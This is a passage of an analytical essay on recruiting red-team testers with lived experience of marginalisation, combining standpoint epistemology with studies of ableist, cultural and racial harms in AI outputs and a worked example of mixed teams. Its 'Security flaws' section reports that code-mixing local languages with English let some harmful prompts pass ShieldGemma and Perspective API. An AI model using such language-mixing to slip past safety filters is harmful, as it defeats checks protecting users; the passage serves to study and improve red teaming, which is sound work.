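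A model told to look for ableism may find much of what a general filter misses. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, tested this with short stories GPT-4o had written about disabled people. They recruited 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases, explain the problem and suggest corrections, then combined the results into one set of notes for each story. GPT-4o produced a second set. Another 106 disabled people then read both sets, believing that both came from an AI.

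These readers agreed with each set 72.3% of the time on average. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's notes, 23.4% preferred the human ones and the rest had no preference. One autistic reader had not thought the story was ableist until they read the AI's notes. This is further evidence against automatic privilege, and it suggests that some ableism can now be recognised without a disabled person taking part. GPT-4o presumably learned to do this from what disabled people had written.

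The result does not show that GPT-4o could replace disabled testers. Agreeing with a note is easier than writing one, and readers who judge two sets of notes may not notice what both left out. GPT-4o also helped write the human notes, by drafting summaries of the explanations and corrections that the researchers then edited. Readers complained that these notes were wordy and inconsistent, so the preference may be mostly about style. Still, an organiser who wants to know whether recognising a harm takes rare knowledge should now ask whether an AI model, and not just a non-disabled colleague, can recognise it.

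Disabled people also disagree about what is harmful. In one of Smith and colleagues' stories, a blind character feels "a sense of accomplishment" as she makes coffee, and a third of participants considered the line ableist. Kim and colleagues' labellers agreed least about pity and erasure, with kappas of only 0.09 and 0.18. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, which outsiders can often recognise too. Two testers are therefore least likely to agree about the harms for which lived experience seems most necessary.

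### Images that break local norms

Image generators can fail in ways that only someone who knows the place will notice. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested prompts and later discussed the images. They found that models failed to depict well-known cultural subjects, let a dominant culture stand in for others, and repeated stereotypes. The study did not include outsiders for comparison. All the participants spoke English, 17 were academic researchers, and the organisers did not recruit by caste or class, so the study offers little evidence of what poorer or lower-caste South Asians would have noticed.

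A test that is open to everyone can still fail to attract testers from some regions. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) was an online contest in which anyone could try to get AI models to generate harmful images. Some people in Africa viewed the contest's information page, but nobody there submitted a prompt.

For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, where students submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images. One Ghanaian prompt asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are a people of Ghana and Togo, but the model produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep. Another prompt asked for an African man waving, and the image showed him using his left hand, which the tester's community frowns upon. Other images showed Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which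 is taboo, and a monitor lizard inside an Indian house, which is a bad omen.

All of these are visible in a single image, break a norm the community already knows, and would escape most people elsewhere. Whether all of them are harms is less clear. Someone who requests a picture of a lizard in a house and gets one has received what they asked for, and Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do about omens. The surgeon is a much clearer failure, because the prompt named an Ewe person and the image did not show him.

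Knowing about the Tuesday taboo also does not require being marginalised within Ghana, since a wealthy Ga businessman would know it as well as a poor fisherman. Many of these findings support recruiting people from the culture in question, but not its oppressed members in particular. *Amplify Initiative* (2025), which collects adversarial queries about Africa, recruits on this basis, choosing people for professional or academic expertise in topics such as health. The argument from marginalisation is more relevant to other findings, such as images that gave dark skin to South Indian street vendors or made ordinary Indian streets look filthy.

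Rastogi and colleagues used the same submission form as Adversarial Nibbler to compare the two sets of prompts. They estimate that 57% of the Nibbler's participants were in North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both sets. The students' prompts covered a wider range of cultural references, including food, ritual and social customs, while the Nibbler's tended to refer to art. But 74% of the Nibbler's prompts contained some cultural reference, compared with 58% of the students'.

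This comparison cannot separate the effect of who the testers were from the effect of how they worked. The students had training workshops, pay, supervisors and regular feedback that encouraged them to draw on their own lives. They also wrote more than eight times as many different prompts, which alone would tend to widen the range. One person had written a large part of the Nibbler's collection. The students found failures that the contest had not recorded. An equally well-supported team of outsiders would probably have found some of them, but it seems unlikely that they would have thought of the Ga calendar without asking someone.

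### Differences that no single case can show

Representational harm often shows in a single answer, but allocative harm usually does not, because an unfair decision can look fair until somebody compares it with others. The best-known example is a US health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019.

The algorithm selected patients with complex needs to receive extra care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* explains that it used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for it. Black patients had worse access to care, which lowered their costs, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.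 Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one medical centre and warned that the result might not hold elsewhere.

A Black patient with a low score could not have discovered this, because she might really have been healthier than most people on the list. A hundred Black patients comparing their scores would still have needed to know how white patients with the same scores were doing. Their doctors were not much better placed to find it. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* notes that users of such tools, including clinicians, are often unaware of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it because they had many patients' scores and a separate measure of their health.

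Lived experience could have helped earlier. Anyone who has been unable to get treatment knows that low spending does not prove good health. If the developers had told a group of such patients that they planned to predict need from cost, someone might well have objected. That objection would have been a good reason to check the scores, though it could not have shown the size of the disparity.

Sometimes comparing two cases is enough to reveal a harm. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT two résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. When ChatGPT assessed that résumé, it often added praise but subtly played down the candidate's experience. A disabled tester who read only that assessment might notice the gushing tone, but would have trouble telling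 that the experience had been played down. Either she or a non-disabled colleague could see this by comparing the two assessments.

The harms testers can detect depend partly on what the organiser shows them. A participant from Karnataka in Rastogi and colleagues' exercise noticed that a prompt for an Indian bride produced only North Indian weddings. One such image would have been unobjectionable, but the form displayed twelve at a time, which made the pattern visible. Qadri and colleagues showed four images per prompt and caution that this is too few to judge how often a model produces something.

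DisaBench's labellers judged each answer from experience, but one of the main results came from comparing totals. After the disputed cases had a final label, 37.3% of answers to prompts about vision were labelled harmful, compared with 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning disabilities. A blind labeller might have suspected that her group was getting worse answers, but she would have needed the totals to confirm it.

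### Decisions made out of sight

People can also know that something has happened to them without knowing why. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop for 16 queer people at an AI conference. They split into four groups and examined written descriptions of a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot that sells advertising, a system that removes sexually explicit images, and the work of people who label hateful material.

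The group discussing image removal suspected that such systems treat queer bodies as sexual regardless of context. They pointed out that creators often cannot contest a removal or find out what triggered it. Suppose a platform removes a drag performer's photograph. She knows it is gone but not why. A classifier might have mistaken drag for sexual content, another user might have complained, or the photograph might have broken a rule that applies to everyone. To find out, somebody would have to see the platform's rules and records, or upload matched photographs of drag and non-drag performers and compare what happens.

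The participants didn't test a system, and nobody ran a conventional audit for comparison. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot show that technical audits miss these harms. The worksheets' guiding questions may also have pushed the groups towards similar answers. The participants' conclusions are best treated as informed suspicions, though earlier research on content moderation supports some of them.

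In all four cases, the participants traced problems back to how developers had defined the task and collected the data, which is also where the health-care algorithm went wrong. This suggests that developers should tell affected people what a system is supposed to predict and from what data, and ask for their objections, before giving them outputs to attack. A company that keeps these choices secret from its testers will learn less from their experience.

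### Security flaws

*Organization Matters*, the interview study of red teaming in China, distinguishes the search for cyber vulnerabilities from the search for harmful content. Lived experience of oppression helps little in finding cyber vulnerabilities. Prompt injection, for example, requires knowledge of how a model handles its input, and AI attackers are already better at it than people.

Language is a partial exception. The students in Rastogi and colleagues' study often mixed English with local languages, as they would in conversation. The researchers ran the mixed prompts through two safety filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, then translated the non-English words into English and ran them again. A prompt about a man serving raw pork in a "masjid" was rated safe, but the same prompt with "mosque" was rated unsafe. About 39% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English passed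 in the mixed version, as did about 25% of those that Perspective API flagged.

Mixing languages made the filters less consistent, but only slightly more lenient overall. Perspective rated 5.27% of all prompts unsafe in English but safe when mixed, and 4.97% the reverse. ShieldGemma's figures were 2.13% and 1.57%. Bilingual testers supplied the prompts for this comparison, but a tester who got one forbidden image by mixing languages could easily have overestimated how reliably this works.

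### Harms that are new or slow to appear

A community learns how people mistreat it from past experience, so its knowledge helps most when a new system repeats an old harm. Its members can recognise an advertisement for conversion therapy wherever it appears. They are less familiar with a chatbot that listens to a teenager coming out and later uses the conversation to choose advertisements. The workshop participants could imagine what might go wrong with such a chatbot, as many thoughtful people could, but few of them can have had much experience of it.

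*Organization Matters* reports that subtle risks to vulnerable users often remained invisible until after a product's release. Testing before release will not catch all of these risks, whoever the testers are, so user complaints and continued monitoring are needed to find the rest.

Other harms build up gradually. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish first-order effects, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using a system. A test of single questions and answers measures only first-order effects. Participants in the queer workshop gave the example of a therapy chatbot that always agrees with a distressed young person, which may make them less likely to seek professional help even though every reply is warm and affirming. The participants also acknowledged that the chatbot might be better than nothing for someone with no safe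 or affirming therapist nearby. Researchers would have to follow users over time to learn which effect is larger.

People may also struggle to notice a slow harm while it is happening to them. Kim and colleagues point out that a reply which feeds a compulsion can look to the user like a correct answer. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks for reassurance a tenth time wants to get it. A tester who has learned in treatment what reassurance does to her is more likely to see the problem. In Toole's terms, having the condition gives a tester evidence, but she also needs the competence to interpret it.

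### Harms to a different group

"Lived experience of disability" covers people who have very little in common. Each of DisaBench's labellers gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in the categories closest to their own disability. This fits Toole's view of habits of attention, but it could equally mean that people take harms to themselves more seriously, since the ratings measured perceived harm and there were no correct answers to check them against.

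Kim, Tanase and Mallon acknowledge that their team had no direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing and relied on workshop participants and published work instead. A blind labeller who judges an answer to a Deaf user may understand pity and exclusion better than most people, but she may know no more than anyone else about sign language or captions.

Disabled people in different countries can also judge the same comments differently. In *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025), 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rated comments for ableism. The Indian participants gave higher average scores to both ableist comments (6.97 compared with 6.47) and comments that were not ableist (2.43 compared with 1.12). The correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.55, where 1 would mean they ranked the comments identically.

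Their reasons differed as well. Indian participants paid more attention to the speaker's intention and relationship to the disabled person, and often wanted to educate the speaker. They rarely drew on the idea of "inspiration porn", a common Western term for treating disabled people's ordinary lives as inspiring. The study had only 45 Indian participants, many recruited through personal contacts and disability organisations, so it is a poor guide to Indian opinion as a whole. Still, it is enough to show that a company launching a product in India should not rely on disabled Americans to test it.

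### How a suspicion becomes a finding

Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. The incident suggested that her skin colour might be the cause but could not prove it, because poor lighting or a bad camera might also have been to blame. One person's experience also cannot show how often a system fails on other faces.

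In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured the problem in a related technology, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin type, and ran them through commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The systems' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

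Buolamwini's experience gave her a reason to ask about skin colour when the companies' overall accuracy figures looked good, and probably made it natural to consider darker-skinned women as a separate group. But the measurements showed how large the gap was and that it appeared in all three systems. They also showed details that a few individual tests could have missed. Face++ made errors on only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, slightly fewer than on lighter-skinned men, so a Black man who tried it on himself and his friends might reasonably have reported that it worked.

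The figures describe products from 2017 and are out of date, but the division of labour still makes sense. Testers' experience often gives them a hypothesis that another method has to confirm. If a tester says an answer is demeaning, her colleagues can rerun the prompt and ask other members of her group whether they agree. If she suspects that a hiring tool gives people like her lower scores, they need to run matched applications through it, and if she thinks a chatbot is making users more isolated, they need to follow its users over time.

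Many red teams are not set up to receive the last two kinds of report. A form that accepts only a prompt and a harmful output has no place for "I think it scores us lower", which may be the most valuable thing a tester knows. The organiser should give testers a way to record such suspicions and assign someone with the necessary data to check them.

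## Mixing testers when every standpoint is partial

A red team recruited from one community gains that community's knowledge, but it also misses whatever its members tend to overlook. Several of the people who developed standpoint theory held that every standpoint, marginalised or dominant, is partial, meaning that people who hold it see some things and miss others. An organiser who accepts this has to consider how testers' knowledge combines, as well as how much each tester knows.

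### Partial views from below

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* retells an example by Terri Elliot in which one person approaches a building and sees an entrance, while a wheelchair user sees stairs and no ramp. But the wheelchair user may not notice that the lift inside never announces its floors, which a blind visitor would find out at once.

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) argued that objectivity means taking responsibility for a limited view from a particular place. She objected to the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. She found it in the traditional image of the detached scientist and also in relativism, because someone who treats every view as equally good avoids having to answer for their own.

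Haraway thought there was good reason to expect a better view from below, meaning from the position of people with less power. People whom others have ignored or misdescribed know how this happens, and are less likely to mistake a powerful group's account for the whole truth. But she denied that their positions were "innocent". They can misunderstand their own lives, so their reports need the same critical examination as anyone else's. Seeing from below also takes skill, even for people in that position.

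She also pointed out that nobody can occupy every subjugated position at once, and criticised the search for a perfect oppressed person who does. A company makes much the same mistake if it hires one disabled Black woman and treats her as its authority on disability, race and gender. That tester may know a great deal about how the three combine in her own life but very little about what a Deaf man faces.

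Haraway's alternative was to join partial views. She argued that because no knower is complete, one person can "see together" with another without claiming to be that other person. This can be read as an argument for mixed teams. However, she added that not just any partial view will do, and that nobody can know in advance which ones will prove valuable. Her warning is sound, but it doesn't give an organiser a method for choosing testers.

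In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), Patricia Hill Collins wrote that each group speaks from its own standpoint and has its own partial knowledge. A group that recognises its knowledge as unfinished can listen to others without giving up its own standpoint or suppressing theirs. The encyclopedia entry *Feminist Epistemology* lists dialogue among the ways she thought people should assess claims to knowledge. If Collins is right, mixing testers from different communities is less useful when they each submit prompts through a web form and never speak to one another.

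The philosopher Uma Narayan questioned the theory's claim that oppressed people have "double vision" because they must learn the dominant group's way of thinking as well as their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the New Zealand Māori, who had to learn English under colonial rule, while the colonisers had no need to learn Māori. If a tester had both views in full, partiality would matter much less, because she would know what a standard tester knows and more.

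Narayan replied in 1989 that double vision has a "dark side". Someone who moves between two worlds may keep them apart, acting as a professional at work and as a member of her community only at home. She may instead imitate the dominant group and suppress the rest of herself entirely. Or she may stay critically engaged with both worlds, which offers the most insight but can leave her feeling that she belongs to neither. Narayan also doubted that people who have to live in two languages usually master both.

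A red-team tester who has learned to succeed in technology companies by never mentioning her background may not start mentioning it just because a manager now finds it useful. And an organiser should check whether someone with rare knowledge of one harm is also as good as her colleagues at everything else, rather than assume it.

### Several margins and no single centre

If every marginalised standpoint is partial, it is harder to say which one a team needs. Bar On (1992), in *Marginality and epistemic privilege*, traced the difficulty to standpoint theory's Marxist origins. Marx saw one central division in capitalism, between owners and workers, so he could single out one group whose position revealed how the whole system worked. Early feminist standpoint theorists applied the same structure to men and women.

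Once theorists recognise several kinds of oppression and deny that any one of them explains the others, they have no single centre from which to measure how marginal a group is. A white working-class woman, a wealthy Black man and a disabled Brahmin are each advantaged in some respects and marginalised in others. Anyone who claims privileged knowledge for one marginalised group must explain why that group in particular has it.

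Ranking groups by how oppressed they are, or scoring people by how many oppressed groups they belong to, would be useless for recruiting testers. A person can be worse off than a colleague in almost every way and still know less about the harm under test. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) also describes such a ranking as a slippery slope.

Most standpoint theorists have instead accepted that there are many standpoints. Collins and bell hooks, for example, developed Black feminist standpoints in response to a feminist movement that often treated middle-class white women's lives as typical. But this raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because people build a standpoint from shared experiences, and focusing on these can hide the differences between them. Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva, who were active in the women's and ecology movements, answered that women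 have often worked across such differences and come to understand their situation better as a result.

Their examples show that solidarity is possible, but they don't rule out losing some of what individual members know. Suppose an organiser asks a panel of disabled people to agree on a list of harms. The list will probably contain what most of them recognise. A harm that only one member has met may drop out, even though the organiser convened the panel to find harms that few people know about. It would be sensible to record each member's suggestions before the discussion.

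### The bias paradox

Partiality also seems to threaten the theory's central claim. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, asked how politically guided research had managed to produce "less partial and distorted" results than research that aimed to be neutral. But if every view is partial, it is not obvious who could make that comparison. The philosopher Louise Antony named the problem the bias paradox in 1993. Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets out a version that runs roughly as follows:

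1. All knowledge is socially situated.
2. Some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
3. If all knowledge is socially situated, nobody can know that some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
4. So nobody can know that claim 2 is true.

In another version, claims 1 and 2 contradict each other. Heikes (2004) argues in *The bias paradox* that this problem arises for anyone, feminist or not, who rejects absolute impartiality but still wants to call some views better than others. It can arise in a red team when one tester finds an answer demeaning, another finds it harmless, and each can explain the other's reaction by that person's social position.

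Premise 3 is the weak one. Engqvist shows why with two imaginary scientists, in a case loosely based on real research. Both want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes that males initiate sex, and spends months trying to discover how they can tell when females are ovulating. Josephine, who is fed up with the way science overlooks females, asks whether the females might be initiating it, and quickly finds that they are.

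Her social position explains why she asked, but the monkeys' behaviour shows that she was right. Engqvist calls a belief subjectively justified if it fits what a person already believes, and objectively justified if that kind of justification also tends to lead to the truth. Social position can affect whether a belief is subjectively justified without determining whether it is objectively justified. The reply depends on the assumption that reality is independent of what people think, which Engqvist says he does not defend. It also works best where both sides accept the same test, as Karl and Josephine presumably do.

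Rolin compares several other solutions in *Philosophy of Science*. In one, Helen Longino argues that objectivity depends on how a community handles criticism. The community needs public places to criticise claims, members who respond to criticism, some shared standards, and equality of intellectual authority, adjusted only for expertise. People with different assumptions should then expose harmful biases by challenging them.

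Critics object that racists and sexists could use these rules to demand a hearing by arguing that theirs is now a minority view. The same problem arises in recruiting testers, because a committed racist would qualify if the only criterion were adding a perspective the team lacks. He might even be good at eliciting harmful outputs, since he would know the latest coded insults, but few organisers would want him deciding which outputs are harmful. A team therefore needs a way to decide which perspectives are worth adding.

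Intemann (2010), in *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory*, combines feminist empiricism, the tradition to which Longino belongs, with standpoint theory to form "feminist standpoint empiricism". In her view, the useful kind of diversity is in social position rather than in values and interests, and which positions matter depends on the subject. As Rolin explains, this approach deals with the bias paradox by testing biases empirically, like hypotheses, and keeping those that help inquiry. Unlike ordinary empiricism, it holds that people may need to organise before they can produce the evidence at all, because others ignore work that challenges them.

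Rolin also defends her own solution, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People trying to settle a question can judge it by assumptions that all of them may rely on until someone gives a reason to doubt them. These assumptions are also situated and open to challenge, but they are enough to compare two views in a particular context. Two testers who disagree about whether a story presents its blind heroine as an object of pity may still agree that it should not treat blind adults as children, so they can begin by asking whether it does.

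Together, these replies are good enough for most red teaming. An organiser doesn't have to be impartial to see that one team found thirty confirmed failures and another found twenty. But such a count shows that a team is "less partial" only in a modest sense. *Standpoint Then and Now*, an overview, says a standpoint could be privileged because it offers a less distorted understanding or because it contains more significant truths. A tester who reports thirty real failures has found more truths than a colleague who reports twenty, but if she also reports sixty harmless answers as insults, her view may be no less distorted than her colleague's.

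The count also depends on who confirms the failures. If the reviewers all share an assumption, they may reject the findings that would have exposed it.

### Better testers or a better mix

There are two different reasons to think that a marginalised tester will improve a team, and Jeong, a sociologist, argues that standpoint theorists often conflate them. According to the epistemic advantage thesis, oppression can make a person a better inquirer if she also develops a critical understanding of it. According to the epistemic diversity thesis, a group does better when its members differ in what they know and assume. This does not imply that any particular member is best.

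Jeong's advantage thesis is more demanding than the one Toole defends. Its strong form is that, among people with equal money, training and other resources, the oppressed are more capable across a whole field of inquiry. Its weak form is that they are better only at some things within the field. For example, a researcher from a low caste may be unusually good at finding out what happens to low-caste women who seek help after a flood, without being a better student of economic development in general. Jeong considers the weak form trivial, no more remarkable than a statistician being good at statistics.

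The weak form of the claim may be trivial as a theory of science, but it covers what an organiser wants to know about a tester. She is valuable if she can find some failures that her colleagues would miss, even if she is no better than they are at eliciting bomb recipes.

According to the diversity thesis, differences help in two main ways. One, which Jeong calls the scope of resources, is that a group can draw on all the evidence, skills and concepts its members bring, and on their ability to notice one another's assumptions. Jeong's example is the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, whose access to Argentine data and interest in it helped him identify and explain phenomena that mainstream economists in Europe and North America had not. In a red team, this matters most for choosing what to test and for elicitation.

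The other is the dispersion of biases. Everyone has biases, but a group is less likely to agree on something false if its members' biases point in different directions. This matters most for recognition. Five reviewers who all mistake a cheerful tone for kindness will all pass the same patronising story. A sixth who doesn't share that assumption can at least prevent the error from being unanimous, even if she has other biases.

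For Jeong, pooling knowledge works only if people communicate openly. On a rival account, diversity can itself improve communication, because people in a homogeneous group tend to be complacent and let weak arguments pass. If so, a new tester might help just by making her colleagues explain themselves. Jeong discusses this as a further possible mechanism, and a red team relying on it should look for evidence in its own discussions.

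The two theses lead to different recruitment policies. If a company says it is hiring someone because her background makes her a better tester, a sceptic can reply that it should test all the applicants and hire those with the highest scores. This reply does not refute the diversity argument, because an applicant with a lower score may still add more to the team.

If every standpoint is partial, recruiting marginalised testers helps by adding what a team lacks, so the benefit lasts only while their group is underrepresented. Some advocates of marginalised testers may not welcome this consequence. A team made up entirely of disabled testers might gain more from a non-disabled recruit than from another disabled one. Under the strong advantage thesis, the team would have no such reason to stop recruiting disabled testers.

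An organiser can create some useful differences between testers without recruiting different people. *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) describes Philip Kitcher's argument that a scientific community benefits from pursuing several theories or methods when nobody yet knows which will succeed. An organiser can get this benefit by telling one tester to use role-play and another to write in Spanish. Jeong accepts that some differences, such as training and methods, can be produced this way, but holds that others, such as gender-specific assumptions, are accessible only through people's social characteristics. Recruiting makes most sense for knowledge that the organiser cannot assign.

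Jeong concludes that standpoint theorists should give up the strong advantage thesis and use the weak one to fill out the diversity thesis. This seems right for red teaming. An organiser who seeks only diversity has no basis for selecting testers by caste rather than by chess-playing or left-handedness. The weak thesis gives a reason to expect that people who have lived with a harm will know something relevant about it, and the diversity thesis explains why that knowledge can improve a team even if these testers are no better than their colleagues overall.

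The best-known mathematical argument for mixed groups supports mixing testers less than its reputation suggests. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about problem solvers who take turns improving a solution until all of them are stuck. Under certain conditions, a large random group will almost surely outperform a group of the best individuals, who tend to get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this result follows almost entirely from the conditions. They guarantee that somebody in the pool can improve any solution short of the best, so a large enough random group is bound to succeed, while the group of "best" solvers can be copies of one solver. The theorem also does not connect ways of solving problems with race, gender or disability.

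### A worked example

An invented example shows how a mixed team can win without any such theorem. Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures waiting to be found. Seventy are general, 20 affect a community called X, and 10 affect another called Y. The company can hire standard testers or testers from X, and all of them work for the same length of time. Each has the following chance of finding any given failure:

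| Tester | General failure | Failure affecting X | Failure affecting Y | Average number found alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 36.5 |
| From X | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 31.5 |

On average, the X tester finds five fewer failures in total than the standard tester, so the strong advantage thesis does not hold for her. A company that hired purely on individual scores would choose two standard testers.

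To see what a pair finds, assume that the testers work independently, meaning that whether one finds a given failure makes no difference to the other's chance of finding it. The pair then misses a failure only if both miss it. A standard tester misses half of the general failures and an X tester misses 70%, so together they miss 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% and find the other 65%, which is 45.5 of the 70. The same calculation for the other cases gives these averages, rounded to one decimal place:

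| Pair | General (of 70) | Affecting X (of 20) | Affecting Y (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard testers | 52.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 55.4 |
| Two X testers | 35.7 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| One of each | 45.5 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 57.0 |

The mixed pair finds the most failures because a second standard tester repeats much of what the first has found. She adds 18.9 new failures on average, while an X tester adds 20.5. If the first tester is an X tester, a standard tester adds more than a second X tester would, which is why two X testers find the fewest. The better choice of tester therefore depends on who is already on the team.

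The mixed pair finds 7 fewer general failures than two standard testers, but about 8.6 more that affect X. Its overall lead of about 1.6 depends on counting every failure equally. Two standard testers would do better if a failure affecting X counted for less than about 0.8 of a general one, while the mixed pair would do much better if it counted for twice as much.

The mixed pair's small lead can also disappear if members of X brief the standard testers. Suppose the briefing raises each standard tester's chance of finding a failure affecting X from 0.05 to 0.15, with everything else unchanged. Two standard testers would then find 59.0 failures and the mixed pair would find 58.0. The two pairs find the same number when the chance is about 0.11. So two standard testers can be the better pair even if they remain far worse than members of X at finding these failures, because they are better at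 finding the 70 general ones. The company would still need people from X to advise the testers.

The independence assumption probably understates the mixed pair's lead. Two testers with similar training and backgrounds are likely to think of similar prompts, so their lists will tend to overlap more than the calculation assumes. If the standard testers' lists overlapped more than the mixed pair's, the mixed pair's lead would grow. But some failures are easy for everyone to find, which increases the overlap in every pair. Because the numbers are made up, they show only that a mixed team can find more failures and what its lead depends on. An organiser would need real results to know whether a mixed team does find more.

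All three pairs find only about one of the ten failures affecting Y, so a company that called the mixed pair diverse would know no more about Y than before. Suppose the company can now add a third tester to the mixed pair. Suppose also that testers from Y find failures affecting Y as well as testers from X find failures affecting X. They find failures affecting X as well as standard testers do, and general failures as well as X testers do.

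| Third tester | Failures affecting Y found (of 10) | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.4 | 70.2 |
| From X | 1.4 | 69.5 |
| From Y | 5.5 | 69.3 |

The totals are almost equal, and the Y tester comes last only because fewer failures affect Y. Hiring whoever adds most to the count will tend to pass over testers from small communities, however badly the product treats those communities. This is a practical case of Bar On's problem. The counts don't determine which margin matters most, so the organiser has to decide, perhaps by asking how serious the failures are likely to be and whether people from Y will depend on the product.

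No budget can pay for a tester from every community. The organiser can at least publish which communities had nobody on the team, so that readers do not take a short list of failures affecting one of those communities as a sign that the chatbot treats that community well.

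## Recruiting, training and protecting the testers

Suppose an organiser wants to know how a chatbot demeans Deaf people. She could invite anyone who says they are Deaf, ask applicants what hearing people have said to them, or ask a Deaf organisation to suggest testers. She could also give every applicant, Deaf or hearing, a few transcripts and hire those who notice the most demeaning content. Each method selects different people. Any Deaf testers she hires will spend hours prompting the chatbot to insult them.

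### Four ways to recruit

Recruiting by demographic label takes only one question on a form, but the organiser still has to decide how many people to recruit with each label. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a call for "representative" participants can mean a variety of views, a group in proportion to the population, or extra places for marginalised people. A red team looking for harms to Deaf people needs the extra places, since a team of twenty that mirrored the population might include no Deaf people. A label is also a poor guide to what someone knows, because a person who lost their hearing at seventy might tick the same box as one who grew up signing.

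Asking about experience is more precise. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study of prejudice against South Korea's regional universities, Kim, Lim and colleagues asked applicants to describe times when the prejudice had upset them. This helps exclude people who belong to the group but have hardly noticed the prejudice. But it also favours people who can put their experience into words. Someone who, like Carmita Wood, has no name for what happened to them might write a poor application.

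Community organisations can find people whom a company's own advertisements would not reach. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing AI and found that most recruited through organisations. The study also included interviews with five AI researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal contacts. One said that approaching strangers was harder but often necessary, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Another described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a single collaboration. Some groups distrust researchers because of how their university has treated the community in the past, and most have their own priorities. The interviewers already knew all five researchers and spoke to no community groups, so the study provides little evidence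 about why the groups refused.

The last route is to recruit people who can show that they understand the harm, whatever their identity. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared feminist and anti-racism activists with crowdworkers recruited without selection. Both groups labelled 6,909 tweets. By majority vote, the crowdworkers marked 5.8% as racist and 19.0% as sexist, while the activists marked 1.4% and 13.1%. Software trained and tested on the activists' labels also scored higher than software trained and tested on the crowdworkers' labels.

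This makes the activists look more discerning, but the study had no independent answers to check either group's labels against. The activists put more tweets in the "neither" category, which makes a high score easier to get, and they could skip tweets they were unsure about. The comparison is evidence that knowledge changes what people flag. Waseem did not report the activists' race or gender, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether members of the targeted groups do better.

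Attitudes matter as well. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) studied 109 people who labelled tweets for sexism and found that their sexist attitudes affected how often they agreed with experts. An organiser could give applicants a questionnaire about their attitudes, but people who want the job can guess the right answers. A short trial is harder to fake. She could give applicants ten transcripts, some with subtle insults and some harmless, and ask them to explain what, if anything, is wrong with each.

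If the existing team writes and marks that trial alone, however, it will select people who notice what the team already notices. Members of the affected group should help choose the transcripts and see any answers the team wants to mark wrong. With that precaution, it is probably best to find applicants through several organisations, choose among them with the trial, and use demographic labels mainly to see which groups are missing.

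### Who reaches the room

All four routes depend on who hears about the work and can take it up. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), Táíwò uses a story about a journalist called Helen to explain why this is a problem. She offered to let him take over an article she was planning, because he is Black and she had no idea what that was like. But the article was about a kind of poor neighbourhood where neither of them had grown up.

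Táíwò explains how he came to receive the offer. A 1965 change in US immigration law favoured skilled workers and helped his parents move there from Nigeria. Their income and education helped him into advanced classes at school, then into university and a professorship. Each step selected people whose lives differed from those of most Black Americans and most Nigerians. The same facts that set him apart from the people Helen had in mind also led her to ask him. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, the two of them would probably never have been on the phone.

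He calls the result "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control the attention and resources meant for the whole group. He mainly criticises the habit of deferring to whoever happens to be present, but his argument about selection applies to recruitment even if nobody defers.

An online red team selects people in much the same way. Testers need a good internet connection, a private place to work and a few free hours. They usually need to read English and must be comfortable signing a technology company's contract. A software engineer from an oppressed caste may meet all these conditions and know how colleagues hint at her background, but she is less likely to know what happens when a sewer cleaner from the same caste asks a chatbot, by voice in Bhojpuri, how to claim unpaid wages.

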